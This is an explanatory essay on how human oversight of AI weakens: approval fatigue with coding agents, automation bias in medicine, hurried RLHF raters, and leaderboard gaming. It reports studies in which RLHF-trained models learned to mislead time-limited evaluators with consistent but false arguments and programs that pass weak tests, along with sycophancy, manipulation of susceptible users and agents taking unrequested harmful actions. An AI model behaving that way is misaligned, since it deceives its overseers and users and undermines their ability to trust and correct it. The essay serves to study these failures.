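Engineers faced this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators who had to watch an automatic process and take over when it failed. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The operator also has to take over at the most difficult moment, after little recent practice.

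In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two flight-simulation tasks while an automated system watched the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant level of reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system kept changing between reliable and unreliable. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Most people who supervise coding agents have other work to do, so their situation is closer to the one that produced complacency.

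### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

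Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier, which screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

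Falling expectations and habit would both produce such a decline. But if they built up during the session, they can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. Testers may have brought the habit from earlier work with coding agents. They may also have failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

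The decline is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group or whether it chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic was also promoting the classifier, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and people might read more carefully when they are. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so it's unclear whether the 143 had recognised the danger or just refused a lot of requests. The experiment also didn't vary what testers believed about the agent, so it can't show whether a better reputation would have made them less careful.

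In a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action without recommending approval. People explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped, according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

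Low catch rates are common in other kinds of review too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in scientific manuscripts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught a similar share of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

The peer reviewers had to search whole documents, while Anthropic's testers had to judge only one command, so the testers' 13.6% is a poor result by comparison. But the peer reviewers missed most of the errors even though no AI's past success could have made them complacent. A missed error is therefore weak evidence that a good record caused the reviewer to stop looking. The difference between early and late requests is better evidence, despite its flaws.

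### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic says most of these requests are probably safe, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex.

A user's approval rate alone can't show whether they are catching dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, and someone who never reads the requests would approve all 1,000. A user who approves 970 refuses more requests than the perfect reviewer does, but could still have let most of the dangerous ones through. To judge the user, we would need to know which 30 requests they refused.

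Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Since then, users may have become less careful and the agent may have become better at avoiding actions people would refuse, either of which would raise the rate.

Some direct evidence shows that harmful actions get through manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a company's live database would count as serious. Because all these sessions had been flagged, the share in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

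Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. So people who approve almost every command can still disagree with Claude.

But the gap doesn't prove that they ignore the commands. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach, which is easy to change before work begins. Users also have more information when they review a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, which gives very little information, while plans and displays of changed text give the most.

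Some commands are almost impossible to judge from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code is in that file to run. The researchers linked 105 of 290 incident reports to problems with user review. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Reading more carefully would have done little in those 31 cases, because the request lacked the necessary information.

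When a command is readable, though, reading it is almost always worth the time. Suppose reading takes ten seconds and catches 70% of dangerous commands, each of which would destroy eight hours of work. By the earlier formula, reading is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 2,000 commands is dangerous. A user can sensibly skip a closer look at a command that lists files, but has to glance at it first to know what it does.

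The 97% figure also leaves out permissions that users grant in advance. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users who would approve everything may therefore see few requests, so the figure would overrepresent more careful users.

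Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed a coding agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve its commands without close review. They asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action this way. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

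Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who didn't know of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands. All of these findings are based on self-reports.

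Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people's decisions depended on an action's risk, whether it fitted the task and how familiar they were with the agent. How closely they looked at the action also depended on trust and time pressure. This suggests that some quick approvals are deliberate, but the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a settled preference.

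The 97% approval rate probably reflects a mixture of safe requests, requests that nobody could judge, and requests that people didn't read. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

### Radiologists after ten correct suggestions

Anthropic's testers saw a run of ordinary requests, but nobody set out to convince them that the agent was reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to convince radiologists that an AI system was reliable. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from the AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

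| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the images wrong. An overseer's skill can therefore matter a great deal when the AI is wrong, even if it makes no visible difference when the AI is right.

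The radiologists had some reason to trust the suggestions. Under Laplace's rule, someone who had seen ten correct suggestions would expect about three wrong ones in the next forty, not twelve. The radiologists might have become more suspicious as the errors appeared, but this would have happened reliably only if the researchers had told them the correct categories. Without those, a radiologist who disagreed with a suggestion couldn't know whether it was wrong.

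Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the second-to-last column, so the gap between the last two columns overstates the damage done by wrong advice. More importantly, no comparison group started without the ten correct cases, so we can't tell how many radiologists would have followed the wrong suggestions without that record, whether because the images were difficult or because they thought an AI had read them.

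In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also points out that the error rate in the mammography study was far higher than in real systems and that no patient depended on the ratings. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of the deference in the mammography study may therefore be deference to advice in general.

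RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also reports that the radiologists' average reading time fell over the course of the experiment. They may have been looking less closely, but people get faster at using a new program with practice.

In an eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases both with and without AI. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. But the test set contained unusually many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

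### Physicians with AI training

If overseers follow wrong advice because they don't understand AI, training might solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

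Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes per case. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians got the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

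The group with unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice also chose the right diagnosis as their top choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got unmodified advice. If the errors had no effect on those, the adjusted loss on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the flawed advice.

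Training didn't fully protect the physicians in this trial, but because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Unlike Dratsch's team, the researchers didn't first build up a record of correct answers. Any trust the physicians had in ChatGPT came from their training, their own experience or ChatGPT's reputation, and the trial doesn't separate these.

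### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The experiments so far lasted a session or less. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage can build up over months, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person supervising it gets less practice at gathering evidence, comparing options and noticing when something looks wrong. These skills then weaken, and beginners may never develop them. The person becomes less able to judge the agent's work and so relies on it more. Meanwhile, as agents improve, the remaining errors are the unusual ones that take the most skill to catch.

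This position paper extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and draws on other people's research, some of it only loosely related to oversight. For example, it cites a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

The argument also combines loss of attention with loss of skill. A break might restore reviewers' attention but wouldn't restore their skill. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is at most evidence about attention. Nobody tested whether the late group would have been alert again the next morning.

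The most direct evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without the AI in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, a large drop for three months. But the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

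Dratsch's results suggest why a loss of expertise would matter. The very experienced radiologists were best at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions, although there were only five of them. If working with AI made experts more like beginners, their results would look the same until the AI made a mistake.

Other evidence suggests that people adapt. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than judging every step. The high rejection rate for plans also fits this explanation. Overseeing work this way could be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of commands. But users may also interrupt more because agents that run unsupervised for longer give them more reasons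 to.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is a good reason not to rely on the comparison. But the usage records are of people using agents, and they suggest that at least some users are changing how they supervise rather than just giving up.

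Large medical trials also show that people can do better overall with AI even if they sometimes accept its mistakes. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If the AI made the radiologists less attentive, it still helped them find more cancers overall.

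This result doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because the trial measured how well radiologists did with the AI, not what they could still do without it. To find out whether using AI weakens unaided skill, a study would need to test the same overseers without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with a similar group that never used it. The Polish study tested before and after but had no comparison group.

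## How hurried approval shapes the models trained on it

When an annotator approves a wrong answer, developers may train a model on the mistake. The harm depends on how carefully annotators can work and how the errors they miss affect the model.

### Minutes per task

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts a Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers from Google's Gemini. One rater started with 30 minutes per task, but six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another worker said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for more senior raters. In December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors skip questions outside their expertise and told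 them to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, records similar complaints in a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One worker had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Another described getting five minutes' pay for reviewing a video, however long the review took.

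Under rules like these, annotators are not paid for extra time spent checking and bear almost none of the loss from an error they miss, so it makes financial sense for them to check very little.

Payment by the item creates a similar incentive. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which a company paid its own 7 annotators by the hour but paid 40 outside annotators for each conversation it accepted. If it rejected one, the annotator might have to redo it without extra pay. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalls software that gave a task to someone else when time ran out. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer.

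The union found its respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. None of these accounts includes a measure of rating quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes that there is little direct evidence about the people who rank answers for RLHF, and that it is unclear whether strain changes their rankings.

### Corrections that take extra effort

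Experiments can show how the design of a task affects which errors annotators miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and planted errors, such as a number from the wrong year. Everyone could mark a figure as incorrect, but half then had to type in the right one.

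Having to type a correction led people to make fewer corrections and accept more of the wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people without the extra step. A fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy.

For training, though, accepted errors may be worse than needless corrections. Different people make different needless corrections, which partly cancel out in a large dataset. An AI's errors tend to follow a pattern that a model trained on them can learn. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research finding that errors were more systematic when people reviewed a machine's labels than when they labeled from scratch.

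Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules in a way that took some understanding to notice. A dataset reviewed like this would contain few typing errors and many conceptual ones.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The mix of figures also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, sceptics would have caught fewer errors and made more needless corrections.

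Two other changes had no detectable effect: offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and making the first three figures all right or all wrong. The second result is some evidence against the idea that a good record quickly makes people stop checking, but three figures is a very short record. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

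### How ratings become a reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer's quality:

- *true correctness*, which experts without a time limit or a full set of tests would establish
- *human approval*, meaning the judgment of a person with limited time
- the *proxy reward*, an automatic score that stands in for human approval during training.

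Developers want true correctness, collect human approval and train on the proxy reward. In the usual form of RLHF, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, it is 73%.

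The model in training, called the *policy*, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. People don't rate the answers at this stage, because there are far too many.

A reward model learns the cues that annotators favour from their choices. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in which the hesitant one is right and the confident one is wrong, and they choose the confident answer unless they find its error. If they have time to find the error in 70% of the pairs, the right answer wins 70% of the comparisons, and the reward model should score it about 0.85 points higher. If a shorter timer cuts that to 40%, the wrong answer wins 60% of the comparisons and should score about 0.41 points higher. The reward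 model predicts the annotators' choices correctly in both cases, but in the second it rewards the wrong answer.

Even if correct answers still score higher, training may change the policy's tone more easily than its accuracy. Suppose a correct answer adds 2 points and a confident tone adds 1. A policy that is right 60% of the time and always sounds hesitant would gain an average of 0.8 points per answer by becoming right every time, but 1 point by always sounding confident. It may also be unable to become right every time, while sounding confident is easy.

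### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues were the first to show directly that ordinary RLHF can produce models that mislead human evaluators. In earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers had usually told the model to deceive people or trained it with rewards designed to produce bad behaviour.

One task was to answer questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be careful.

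In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, so neither version's reputation could influence them.

The researchers trained with two rewards for the question-answering task. The "task-specific" reward imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the "general" reward imitated preferences that users had expressed on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this checking, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

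| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the rise in approval was mostly undeserved. The false positive rate on programming rose by 18.3 percentage points. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators picked the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

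Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

Training made the model's wrong answers harder to catch in a quick check. Before training, its arguments for them often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations fitted the answers better. An evaluator with three minutes can notice a contradiction but doesn't have time to search a whole passage for the sentence that a selective quotation leaves out.

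After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. Yet the evaluator found no failure in the trained model's program, while the original model's failed a test the evaluator wrote.

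Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs by looking for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than chance, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The part that hurry played

Evaluators had the same time limits before and after the model was trained, so the experiment shows how optimisation affects hurried evaluators but not how much of the damage came from time pressure. With an hour per passage, they might have rejected most of the wrong answers from both versions of the model, or the trained model's arguments might still have misled them.

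None of the three rewards came from ratings made under an imposed time limit. People with no time limit made the judgments behind the task-specific reward, and the programming reward only imitated quick checks. The general reward may well have been trained on hasty ratings, because Chatbot Arena's users set their own pace, and Wen and colleagues note that people often spend as little as a minute on ratings of this kind. But the researchers didn't vary that time. To test whether a short time limit leads to a misleading model, researchers would need two groups of annotators to rate the same answers, one in a hurry and the other with plenty of time. They could then train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the results.

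When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports the idea that imperfect rewards caused the problem.

The models were also small and are now very old. The study used versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 could normally process only about 4,000 tokens at once, less than the average passage, so it may often have lacked the text it needed to find the right answer. In that case, training could have raised its score mainly by improving its arguments. A stronger model with the whole passage would have had more room to improve its accuracy.

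A group including the AI safety researcher Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original conclusion. They disputed that this experiment is good evidence of how often standard RLHF rewards a model for misleading people, but they didn't dispute that training on people's approval can do so. The effect sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to today's models.

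### Sycophancy

Better evidence from real products is about *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is an obvious way to win approval, because a user can see at a glance whether an answer agrees with them.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They also found that, in existing human preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy. But the model being trained was sycophantic from the start, so ratings weren't the only cause.

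In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which take a second to give and require no checking. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers who judge progress by approval can also mistake a more pleasing model for a better one.

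Later research suggests that the incentive remains. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the model more, so training on such ratings would reward sycophancy.

Average ratings can also hide the harm if only a few users are easy to manipulate. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved normally with the rest. Real users may be harder to exploit, but a developer who checked a random sample of these conversations would have seen very little wrong.

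### How much training still depends on quick ratings

Developers now have alternatives to quick ratings, especially for programming and mathematics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that developers wanted them because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception, because a computer can automatically check whether code runs.

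The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach with its R1 model, released in January 2025. It rewarded the model for reaching the right answers to mathematics problems and for writing code that passed tests. In the early stages, it avoided reward models because the model being trained might learn to exploit them. But it later used reward models of human preferences for general questions whose answers a program could not check.

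Automatic checks can have the same weakness as hurried people. Wen's programming reward was fully automatic, but the trained model still produced wrong programs that looked right. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and the reward used only two. Tests protect against this to the extent that they cover the required behaviour, whether a person or a computer runs them.

For work without simple tests, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. On one project in the Verge investigation, each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Someone who spends hours deciding what makes an answer good is much less likely to rely on tone than someone with five minutes to rate it. But a person or an LLM judge still has to compare each answer with the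 rubric, and style can influence them where the criteria are vague.

Job advertisements also suggest strong demand for skilled workers. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. That rate is more than three times the median pay in the union's survey, but advertised rates aren't earnings, and the site covers many kinds of work.

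People still do ordinary rating work. When the rubric project ended, one of its workers took another job from the same company, rating how well a chatbot followed instructions in conversations and whether its tone was suitable. AI companies rarely publish how much of their training depends on such ratings, so it's hard to say how far that share has fallen.

Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, the scores could still shape the product. A company that builds ten versions of a model and releases the one raters like best has selected for approval without training on any ratings. Choosing among ten versions is much weaker optimisation than RLHF, which can adjust a model over many thousands of scored answers, but it still favours the version that best pleases raters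 who had little time to check.

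## How model reputations are made and manipulated

The scores a company uses to choose which model to release often become public, and overseers then form an opinion of the model before seeing any of its work. Morabito's experiment showed that a page of such scores can change how intelligent a model seems. Overseers also hear about models from developers' own reports, outside assessors and other users.

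### Word of mouth

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025 about the AI assistants they used and why they had adopted each one. ChatGPT attracted people through its interface, Claude through the quality of its answers and DeepSeek through word of mouth. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a 5-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit could explain this difference, but people who have already left one product may also be harder to please. The researchers recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks, so the results describe keen users.

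The most popular assistant isn't necessarily the most trusted. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%, but 59% of the people who ranked both for trust put Claude higher. Zou points out that the survey can't show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or whether people choose assistants they already trust.

### How a blind-voting ranking works

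The best-known public ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena and later Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote, so a famous name shouldn't affect it.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that mostly faced strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model a rating R, and the operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes:

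probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

If model A is 100 Elo points ahead of model B, the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) predicts that A will win 64% of the votes between them. If B is also 100 points ahead of model C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Reward models in RLHF use the same formula on a different scale.

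Voters still prefer the lower-rated of two models about 36% of the time, leaving ties aside, when the gap is 100 points, even though such a lead looks decisive in a ranking. The rating also measures approval, not correctness, so a reviewer can't learn from it how often the model is wrong.

### What adjusting for style changes

Blind voting hides a model's name, but voters can still see the style it learned from ratings. In August 2024, the operators published *Does Style Matter?*, an analysis that added terms to the formula to account for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The adjusted formula estimates how often a model would win if its answers had the same style as its opponent's.

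Length had by far the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent, on the operators' measure, gained the equivalent of about 43 rating points, which raises an even chance of winning to about 56%. Formatting had much smaller effects. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site later made the adjusted ranking its default.

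The adjustment covers only features that a program can count, so it doesn't remove the advantage of a confident tone or of agreeing with the user. It may also remove too much, because some long answers win by including useful information that short ones leave out, and the formula doesn't distinguish this information from padding.

### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one version quickly placed near the top of the ranking. People couldn't download that version, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank was relying on the results of a different model. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When they added the downloadable version, it placed about 32nd.

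A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the ranking had deeper problems. They studied about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names. In the three months leading up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 counting a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 in that period, and academic laboratories tested none. The companies could then publish the best result and keep the rest private.

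Publishing only the highest score from several versions of a model inflates that score even if every version is equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 10 identical models would score about 15 points above its true rating on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points above. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the highest score breaks that assumption.

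Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's operators replied that the identical models' scores were within the expected margin of error, about 20 points either way. The gap was indeed small, since a 17-point lead predicts that the higher model wins only 52% of votes. But the models' scores were so close together that 17 points was enough to move a model past four others. People who look only at the rankings can therefore see a large difference between two copies of the same model.

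The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. In one of the paper's simulations, testing 10 versions raised the score by about 100 points. The operators objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

New votes reduce the effect of luck, because quadrupling the number of votes halves the random error. But if voters prefer a version because it flatters them, new votes will only confirm its popularity. The operators think it's good that testing helps companies find their best models. Whether they're right depends on how closely voters' preferences match what the model's users need.

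Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena's operators answered that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the real ranking. A similar effect there is still plausible, because ArenaHard's results usually follow the real ranking closely.

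Both sides had interests in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The operators said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than they had tested for OpenAI or xAI. They also said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024. According to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, investor research by Sacra, the companies that Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations.

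The rules later changed in some of the ways the researchers wanted. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), a score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. A company that offers early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the publicly launched version, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. In the earlier data, the researchers had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing without an announcement, when the official list had 47.

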